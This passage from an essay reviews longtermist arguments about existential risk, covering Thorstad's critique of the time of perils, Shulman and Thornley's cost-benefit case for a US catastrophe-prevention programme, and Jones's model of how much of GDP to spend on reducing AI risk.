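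The point about unity relies on how much a government has at stake, which is a poor guide to how far the risk would fall. If rivalry between states causes much of the risk, ending that rivalry could reduce the risk by far more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad's broader complaint is harder to answer, because neither Sagan nor Ord explains in detail why wisdom should grow so quickly or lower the risk so far.

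Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. An AI system that had taken over the Earth, or people determined to spread a pathogen, could probably reach Mars too, though an accidental laboratory leak might not. Settlements around other stars would be much better protected, but they may be thousands of years away, and if the risk is 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries.

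Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted in 2020. Some workers produce consumer goods and others produce safety, and better technology makes both groups more productive. The risk at any time depends on the output of each:

risk = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they would lose more in a catastrophe. A society that allocates its workers well will therefore move more of them into safety work. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve and have looked for in pollution. But Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if consumption raises risk much faster than safety work lowers it and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

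Thorstad objects that rogue AI and engineered pandemics come from new technology rather than from consumption. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argues that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the risk in the model would stay the same, whereas one might expect it to fall once nobody was inventing dangerous things. Thorstad adds that safety research can create new dangers, since technology for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. He also doubts that countries will spend the right amount on safety, because each suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

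Later versions answer the first objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat technology as the source of risk and still find that the risk can rise and then fall under the best policy. Faster progress across all sectors then makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. The exceptions are extreme policy failures and cases where the acceleration itself adds to the risk. In a 2025 revision, they point out that stopping technological progress isn't safe once any risky technology exists.

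The doubt about policy remains, since the falling curve depends on governments choosing well. The 2024 result also concerns progress in every sector at once, so a legislature can't treat it as an argument against delaying one especially dangerous technology, such as AI.

AI may offer the best reason to expect that the period of high risk will be short, but Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. He mentions the possibility of AI putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Advanced AI that did what people wanted might also detect engineered pathogens early, enforce arms treaties and stop hostile AI systems. The danger from AI might also come only once. If people keep control of the first systems more capable than themselves, they would have a head start against any later rogue system.

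This would keep the risk low for a million years only if the controlling AI kept its goals throughout and coped with rivals in distant settlements. Permanent control by a single AI is also one of the catastrophes Greaves and MacAskill most want to prevent. A longtermist who expects AI to end the time of perils is treating the same technology as both the main danger and the main protection, and needs evidence for both claims.

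### If a safe future is only a possibility

Longtermists can reply that they don't need to be confident in the time of perils hypothesis. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring existential risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that, if someone prevents a catastrophe, nothing else kills everyone first. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were sure to follow. Because the blogger starts from a possible future of 10⁵² people, dividing its value by 100 makes little difference.

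The reply also works with smaller numbers. A 1% chance of a safe future with 100 trillion people amounts to a trillion expected lives. If $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it saves ten million of those expected lives at $100 each, which is much cheaper than saving lives with malaria nets. If it cuts the risk by only 1 in 100 million, each life costs $100,000 and the nets are the better choice.

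A commenter on the essay objects that the longtermist case has changed. It first assumed dangerous technology and a large future population, and now also assumes that the same technology can remove all the other risks. People who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept the added assumption, and the commenter thinks many funders would find the argument less attractive with it.

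Ord made a similar reply to Thorstad in an online discussion. He thinks Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will fall to about one in a billion a year. He mentions the nautilus, a sea creature whose family has existed for 500 million years, as evidence that such low risks occur. The comparison is limited because nautiluses, unlike humans, don't face risks from their own technology. Ord also considers it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high than to assume that it will fall. Another participant asked him why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

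It's hard to say how likely the hypothesis is before looking at specific reasons for it. Few quantities rise sharply, then drop to almost nothing and stay there for ever, so a sceptic might start from odds below one in a million. But the main alternative is strange too. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which would be almost impossible at a constant risk of 20% a century. The risk must have been far lower for most of that time, so the sceptic has to believe that it has jumped and will now stay high until humans are extinct.

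Safety work can have enormous value only if there is some chance that the risk is high now and will be very low later. Uncertainty about a constant level of risk is not enough. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is 20% in every century, and a 1% chance that it is 0.01% in every century. The future is then worth about 104v, instead of the 4v it would be worth if the risk were certain to be 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.1v, because that is its value at any constant risk. If the risk is 0.01%, the future is long but there is almost no risk to remove.

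The risk wouldn't have to drop suddenly. If it is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that, humanity has about a 65% chance of never dying out. If civilisation could continue for ever, the value of the future would then have no upper limit. New dangers could still appear after a safe period. A second period of danger lasting two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, would remove 36% of the value of everything after it.

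### The mistakes Thorstad alleges

In his paper on moral mathematics, Thorstad leaves the time of perils aside for most of the argument and accuses longtermists of three mistakes. The first is to treat a small cut in cumulative risk as a small achievement. The value Bostrom gives to a cut of 1 in 100 million assumes a future of a billion years, which is almost impossible unless the risk falls to about one in a million per century or less.

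Keeping the risk that low would also require cooperation between generations that can't monitor or punish one another. If that is the target and one generation runs a risk of 10%, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Ord agrees that this problem is important and has proposed a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a share of a fixed risk budget. But he replies that the programme Bostrom is valuing only has to help humanity survive until something else brings about the long-term fall in risk.

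The second alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the chance that something else will destroy humanity. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. If that risk is 2% a century, the programme lowers it by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years in total. The programme therefore saves two trillion life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

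Thorstad then supposes that the total existential risk is 20% a century. Each century contains a trillion life-years, so surviving this one is worth 1 trillion ÷ 0.2 = 5 trillion life-years, counting the century itself. A cut of 1 in 5,000 in this century's risk saves a billion life-years, at $250 each. If the programme also lowered biological risk in every later century, it would save about five times as many.

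| Assumptions | Life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity otherwise lasts a million years | 2 trillion | $0.125 |
| Total risk of 20% a century; programme works in every century | 5 billion | $50 |
| Total risk of 20% a century; programme works in this century only | 1 billion | $250 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a life-year for about $100, so with both corrections biosecurity costs more per life-year. The result depends heavily on the background risk. If the biological risk is 0.5% and the programme works only in this century, a life-year costs $1,000 at a total risk of 20%, but $50 at 1%.

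Ord accepts that a permanently high risk would make the benefits of lowering risk large rather than overwhelming, and says he made much the same point in *The Precipice*. But he finds a million years a reasonable assumption for the average length of the future, because a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would produce a higher average. He also objects to the word "mistakes", since Thorstad is disputing empirical assumptions rather than the moral arithmetic. He thinks a better criticism would be that these averages depend on a few extremely long futures, which might be a reason to distrust expected value itself.

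The third alleged mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space is available. Demographers expect the world's population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, safety work and malaria nets do equally well if there are 25 billion future lives, which is within that range.

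Population also matters if people settle the stars. Tarsney's break-even time of about 7,400 years depends on rapid settlement. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on to a star five light-years away, as Thorstad supposes, the benefit has to last about 69,000 years to break even.

Ord thinks the number of people a region can support is a defensible rough guide to its long-term population, and probably a better one than extending present trends for millions of years. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even if a very large population has only a 1% chance, the expected number of people falls by only a factor of 100. Thorstad allows for error in the projections, and notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might spread much further than humans would. He adds that anyone who relies on digital minds to reach such large populations may have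 reason to put the safety of those minds ahead of the safety of future humans.

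## A cost-benefit test for the US government: Shulman and Thornley

Thorstad's objections are about how long humanity will last and how many people will ever live, so they don't affect a calculation that leaves out later generations. Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, offer such a calculation for the US government. They ask whether a ten-year programme against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would pass the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. The only benefit they count is a lower risk of death for Americans.

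### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. A constant risk that adds up to 17% over a century is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

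The 17% is a rough total, because Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes. They include some AI takeovers that would leave most people alive, which raises the total, and exclude pandemics that could kill 5 billion people without ruining humanity's long-term prospects, which lowers it.

The programme would pay for vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley add up the costs to $319.6 billion over ten years and round this up to $400 billion. They expect the programme to cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

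- 0.1 points × 5/9 = about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life in 2021. The central figure was $11.8 million. The last step discounts the benefits at 7% a year, on the pessimistic assumption that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the risk falls only at the end of the decade. The benefits still exceed the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to people born later are excluded.

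These assumptions fit the current federal rules for spending programmes. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, reinstated guidance from 1992 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. Under that guidance, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), agencies use a 7% discount rate in their main analysis, focus on benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. At the current value of $14.2 million per life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), the same cut in risk is worth $1.31 trillion. Inflation accounts for part of the rise in this value since 2021, and it will have raised the programme's cost as well.

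### What the programme has to achieve

The $646 billion figure depends on the size of the reduction in risk, not on the total risk estimates of 17% and 1.85%. Those estimates only help to make a reduction of 0.1 percentage points look modest, at about one-eighteenth of the decade's risk.

The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, because there has never been a global catastrophe on this scale and so nobody can check how often such programmes prevent one. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This clarifies what the number means but isn't independent evidence for it. They call 0.1 points a low bar and think 0.5 is a better estimate. Using 0.5 points, the $11.8 million value of a life and a 3% discount rate, they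 get benefits of about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.06 percentage points, which is roughly one-thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. If the true risk for the decade were below 0.06%, the programme would fail the test even if it removed the risk entirely.

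Almost $300 billion of the $319.6 billion goes to measures against pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. The AI spending alone pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. On Ord's estimate of AI risk, which works out at about 1% a decade, safety work would have to remove only about 1/700 of the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low estimate of 0.1% a century, it would have to remove about 15%.

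The table shows how the break-even points change with the value placed on a life. All the rows use a 7% discount rate.

| How lives are valued | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut for the $400 billion programme | Break-even cut for $10 billion on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million per life | $1.31 trillion | 0.03 points | 0.0008 points |
| $7 million per life | $646 billion | 0.06 points | 0.0015 points |
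| $7 million per life, only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 0.08 points | 0.0019 points |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life | $412 billion | 0.10 points | 0.0024 points |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life | $206 billion | 0.19 points | 0.0049 points |

American health analysts often cite $50,000 per year of healthy life as the most a treatment should cost. At that price the whole programme fails the cost-benefit test unless it cuts the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say that the threshold has no special justification and dates from the mid-1990s, and that adjusting it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000. The AI budget is small enough to need only a tiny effect in every row, so the choice of price matters less for AI safety than whether the research works at all.

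The evidence is much better for pandemics than for AI. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the chance of another from 1% to 0.8% a year would therefore be worth $32 billion annually, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. The AI spending can't be checked against past disasters in this way, so a sceptical official could approve the pandemic measures and still refuse the AI budget.

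If the whole programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least five million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million the US government is willing to pay to save one citizen, but donors can save lives abroad for much less than $80,000.

### Why they think longtermism overshoots

Counting later generations would make the programme look far better, and Shulman and Thornley see this as a problem. If a government expected 100 trillion future people, valued each life at $7 million and didn't discount, it should pay up to $7 trillion to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and the same again for the next cut of that size. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion in a year.

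Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it thought the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else and would train to rebuild civilisation. It would pay for these measures by raising taxes and cutting spending on Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts.

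Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. Cost-benefit analysis seldom leads to demands like these, because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. It is also familiar. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave too little weight to the results.

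Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists against counting future lives to argue that a policy's cost per life meets the government's usual threshold, as the $7 trillion example does. Officials set that threshold for people alive today, and a government that funded everything justified in this way would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

None of this shows that longtermism is false. The objection has force because governments spend other people's money, whereas a donor who wants to give up most of their income for later generations doesn't need voters' consent.

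### How much more a longtermist government would do

Shulman and Thornley argue that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, so longtermists would have less reason to ask for more. AI safety research and pathogen monitoring are among the best ways to protect the long-term future, and both already pass the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures that fail it to be much less effective, partly because these would address risks that earlier spending had already reduced.

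They illustrate this with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Whichever the government funds first reduces the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then reduces it by only 0.25.

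The numbers are invented for the example, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk either policy would remove in total. For AI, the difference between the policies depends on how quickly the returns to safety work fall. On their cautious assumptions, a cost-benefit government would stop adding to the AI budget once another $10 billion lowered the risk by less than 0.0015 percentage points. If many possible projects fell just short of that threshold, a longtermist government could remove much more risk. A longtermist might also care a great deal about even a small remaining risk. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the 0.25 percentage points in the pathogen example amounts to 250 billion expected lives.

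Some projects would get almost no funding under a cost-benefit policy, because they do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley call these pure longtermist goods. Their main example is refuges for restarting civilisation, which would save at most a small fraction of the population.

They propose to fund such projects through what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should count this as a benefit. The Justice Department has already done so for a rule on access to buildings, when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If each American would pay $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build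 extensive ones.

The $5 is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley are hopeful partly because of a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today. The survey suggests that longtermists could win people over, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to pay for a refuge.

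Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to raise this willingness to pay by making their case in public, but not to push governments, even in private, to spend beyond it. They think other citizens have reason to fear that longtermists with political power would impose heavy burdens on them. A firm commitment to this limit, they argue, would make it easier for the two groups to work together on measures both want.

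### Ord's reply

In an online discussion of a draft, Ord was sympathetic to the idea that the interests of living people justify substantial spending, but he doubted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support a programme this large. Britain has about a fifth of the US population and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the US figure. The same programme would therefore be worth only about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain, far less than it costs.

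He also pointed out that a government can fund the parts of the programme separately. If the whole programme only just passes, some of its parts probably fail, and a government that followed the test would leave them out. OMB likewise expects agencies to compare versions of a programme at different scales. Ord added that analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative estimates.

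Thornley answered that the main calculation was conservative at almost every step, and that each part would plausibly pass the test on more reasonable assumptions. Smaller countries could share the cost. He agreed that the speculative estimates were a major problem, but noted that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but nobody has a good way to tell whether the guess of 0.1 points is unbiased.

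Considering each part of the programme separately strengthens the case for AI safety spending, because the AI budget needs only a small effect to pay for itself. But the objection to speculative estimates weakens that case more than it weakens the case for the rest of the programme, since the argument for the pandemic measures can rely on the record of past pandemics.

Ord rejected the charge that longtermism overshoots, arguing that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to sacrifice. He added that other moral views also treat extinction as especially bad, for example because it would break a partnership going back 10,000 generations. In *The Precipice*, Ord had suggested raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output,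 with 1% as a possible longer-term target. He thought this was close to what Shulman and Thornley wanted, since their $400 billion programme equals about 2% of one year's US output. Thornley pointed out that the programme would spread the money over ten years, at about 0.2% a year.

Thornley mainly answered that he and Shulman were targeting the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. He accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said they do little to help a government decide how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy. This is a good reason for a budget office to prefer cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't show that the limits Ord describes are arbitrary. Legislatures often have to set budgets without an exact threshold.

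They also disagreed about the word "unacceptable". Ord thought it blurred the difference between policies that can't win support and policies that are wrong. He argued that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, and that people admire those who did so to end slavery. He also argued that a policy can be inefficient without being undemocratic, giving the example of a $10 million safety measure that saves a tenth of a life in expectation, or $100 million per life.

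Thornley agreed about that example. He objected only to policies that go far beyond what citizens would pay, both in proportion and in total cost. He thought governments would be wrong to adopt such policies and unlikely to succeed. He also accepted that longtermist arguments could help win support for spending that passes the test. They still disagreed about whether leaders who find longtermism convincing may spend somewhat more than their citizens would choose to.

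## How much of national income to spend: Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley assess a programme with a fixed price of $400 billion. Economists usually also want to know how large a budget should be, meaning the point at which people would gain more by keeping the next dollar. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates this for AI. He had asked in an earlier paper whether the growth AI might bring is worth the danger. Here he assumes that AI development goes ahead, and his main calculation counts only people alive today.

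### Consumption now or a longer life

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety work. After some years there is a single chance of extinction, which is lower the more people have spent. Anyone who survives it enjoys the rest of their life. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar brings as much benefit through lower risk as it would through consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

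share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value, at which doubling the budget would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He sets the risk at 1%, well below the median answer of 5% or more in a survey of AI researchers. For the value of life, he divides $10 million, a typical figure for US agencies, by average yearly consumption of $56,000 to get about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP, the economy's yearly output, was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

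The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. Half of the 1% risk stays however much people spend. One year's GDP removes half of the rest, a second year's GDP removes half of what is then left, and so on:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × ½^(years of GDP spent)

So spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. People have ten years to spend the money before the danger arrives. By then, someone who is 40 now will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million. Discounting at about 1% a year reduces that value further, to about 122 years of consumption.

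The table shows the share of GDP that Jones finds it best to spend in each of the ten years, and how that share varies when one assumption changes.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
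| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety work can lower the best budget, because less money is then needed to achieve the same reduction in risk. In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present population, and each future person's life is worth twice as much as that of a 40-year-old today, because all of it is still ahead.

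Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and allowing the risk to be as high as 10% raised it to 20.7%.

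### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones came to this question by thinking about the pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. If the risk from AI is at least as high, a similar sacrifice looks reasonable. In 2020 Jones and two colleagues had estimated that people would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. By that estimate, the actual response was modest.

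Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. If spending rises in proportion to risk, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. In the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

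### When the best budget is zero

Whether to spend anything at all depends on what the first dollar achieves. In the baseline model:

return on the first dollar = 6.93 × removable risk × 122

The figure of 6.93 is ten years multiplied by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. That logarithm is the rate at which the removable risk starts to fall if each year's worth of GDP spent on reducing it cuts it in half. With a removable risk of 0.5%, the first dollar spent brings benefits worth $4.23. Returns fall as spending rises, and the budget should grow until an extra dollar brings benefits worth only as much as a dollar of consumption.

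If the first dollar returns less than a dollar, people should spend nothing. Since half of the risk is removable, this happens when 6.93 × 0.5 × risk × 122 is less than 1, which means a risk below about 0.24%. Jones approximates 6.93 as 5 and rounds 122 to 120, which raises the threshold to 0.33%. If the risk is 0.1%, the first dollar returns 42 cents on the exact formula and 30 cents on the approximation, so the best budget is zero on both.

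Doubts about whether safety work can succeed therefore matter as much as doubts about the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks only a tenth of it is removable should spend nothing, and so should someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and thinks half of it is removable. In both cases the removable risk is 0.1%, so the first dollar returns only 85 cents. Moderate doubts can also add up, since halving both the risk and the removable share lowers the return from $4.23 to $1.06.

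### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

An inconsistency in the model greatly affects these results. The model multiplies the effect of spending by ten, because people keep paying for ten years, but subtracts only one year's payment from their consumption. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, yet Jones calculates in the same paper that removing all of the removable risk is worth only 60% of one year's GDP. For a person with an income of $85,000, the ten payments come to about $134,000. They cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

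If we count the cost in all ten years, the first dollar returns 42 cents instead of $4.23. The best budget is then zero at baseline and in every other row of the results table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. So at a risk of 1%, the baseline model doesn't support any spending for the sake of people alive today, but it does if we also count one later generation, which is still far fewer people than the 100 trillion who might live in the future.

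The next table shows how far each assumption could fall, with the others at their baseline values, before the best budget became zero.

| Assumption | Baseline | Threshold in Jones's model | Threshold with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Share of the risk that is removable | 50% | 12% | Zero is best even at 100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 15% | 81% |
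| Value of a life | $10 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |

Jones's model again gives large percentages if the risk is ten times as high. With all the costs included, the best share to spend is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The risk must be about 2.6% to justify spending 1% of GDP a year. Without counting later generations, a government that believes the survey answers can still reach Jones's conclusion, but one that believes the 1% figure can do so only if safety work is more effective than he assumes.

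The simulations change in a similar way. Averaged over all the values Jones allows, the first dollar returns about 50 cents when the risk is at most 2%, and about $2.60 when it can be as high as 10%. The average return is a better guide for a government that has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is right, because the average of the best budgets for each simulation may not be the best single choice.

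The shorter calculation also leaves out nine years of costs. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, so over a decade it amounts to 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. This version always gives a budget above zero, because with a constant effectiveness of 0.01 the first dollars achieve far more than later ones. On the full model's curve, the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the billionth. Whether a 1% risk justifies spending $56 billion a year or nothing depends on which shape is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured that.

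### What a dollar of safety work achieves

Jones has no data on how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from AI, and it's hard to see how anyone could get any. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so his baseline assumption implies that the first $10 billion cuts the risk by about 0.00011 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, $10 billion must cut it by at least 0.0008 points to be worth the cost. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies a cut of 0.01 points, about 90 times as much as Jones assumes.

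On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, the first $1 billion of spending would bring benefits worth $34 billion to Americans alone, valuing each life at $10 million, compared with less than $400 million on Jones's estimate. Jones told an audience in August 2025 that spending $100 billion is "straightforward to justify". Under his baseline assumption about how effective the spending is, that sum would bring Americans benefits worth about $38 billion if the risk is 1%, and $190 billion if it is 5%.

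The model also assumes that extra spending can only lower the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) doubts this. People who work on AI safety often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and the commenter fears that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing, depending on who controlled the money.

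It isn't clear what the money would pay for. Most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops, as Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides from a 2025 meeting of economists. Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok* and says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. Jones's model leaves out the cost of delay, because it assumes that safety measures don't affect income. A legislature therefore can't use the model to decide whether to delay AI, though it can help a finance ministry set a research budget.

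*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models safety spending as a share of computing power. An AI company can do more safety research only by using chips that would otherwise serve customers or support research that makes its models more capable. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and more of the safety work is done early in that period. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These reductions are far larger than Jones's, but they also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge. Gan presents them as results of a conditional scenario rather than as estimates of the real probabilities.

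Another criticism, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would hurt people, without asking what it would gain by doing so. This is a reason to lower the risk estimate, but it doesn't affect how the model uses that estimate.

### Whose money, and whose lives

Jones values lives at what the US government would pay to protect Americans from ordinary dangers. Chevalier compares this with US spending on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She puts that spending at a generous $3 billion and estimates that it cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones uses $7.5 million per life. With Chevalier's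 figure, the best AI safety budget would be zero, even in Jones's original model.

The low figure doesn't prove that Americans care so little about extinction. A government that pays $0.75 million to save a life may be willing to pay much more but not have needed to. Chevalier's inference holds only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. She also suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, which would be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids, since astronomers can at least track asteroids.

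Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States, but so is income per person, so Europeans and Americans would be willing to give up a similar share of income. A country's size makes more difference, as Ord's example of Britain showed, because each dollar a smaller country spends protects fewer of its own citizens. Chevalier warns that other countries may benefit from what the United States and other rich countries spend without contributing themselves. An agreement to share the cost would help, since each country's dollar would then bring in dollars from other countries.

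The level of risk that justifies spending on safety also depends on how patient people are. At the 7% discount rate that Shulman and Thornley use, the threshold risk in Jones's original model would rise from 0.24% to about 0.42%. Jones keeps the discount rate the same however high the risk is, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the danger of extinction itself makes people less patient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. They nevertheless reach a conclusion close to Jones's in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares futures with and without advanced AI and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. They warn that their method treats humanity's attitude to extinction like one person's attitude to risk, and that results relying on this assumption need caution.

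### Could safety research use the money?

In January 2026, Jones still thought the right budget was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Gilson's article, written for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Global spending on reducing existential risk from AI was only just over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate quoted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint from the New York Times.

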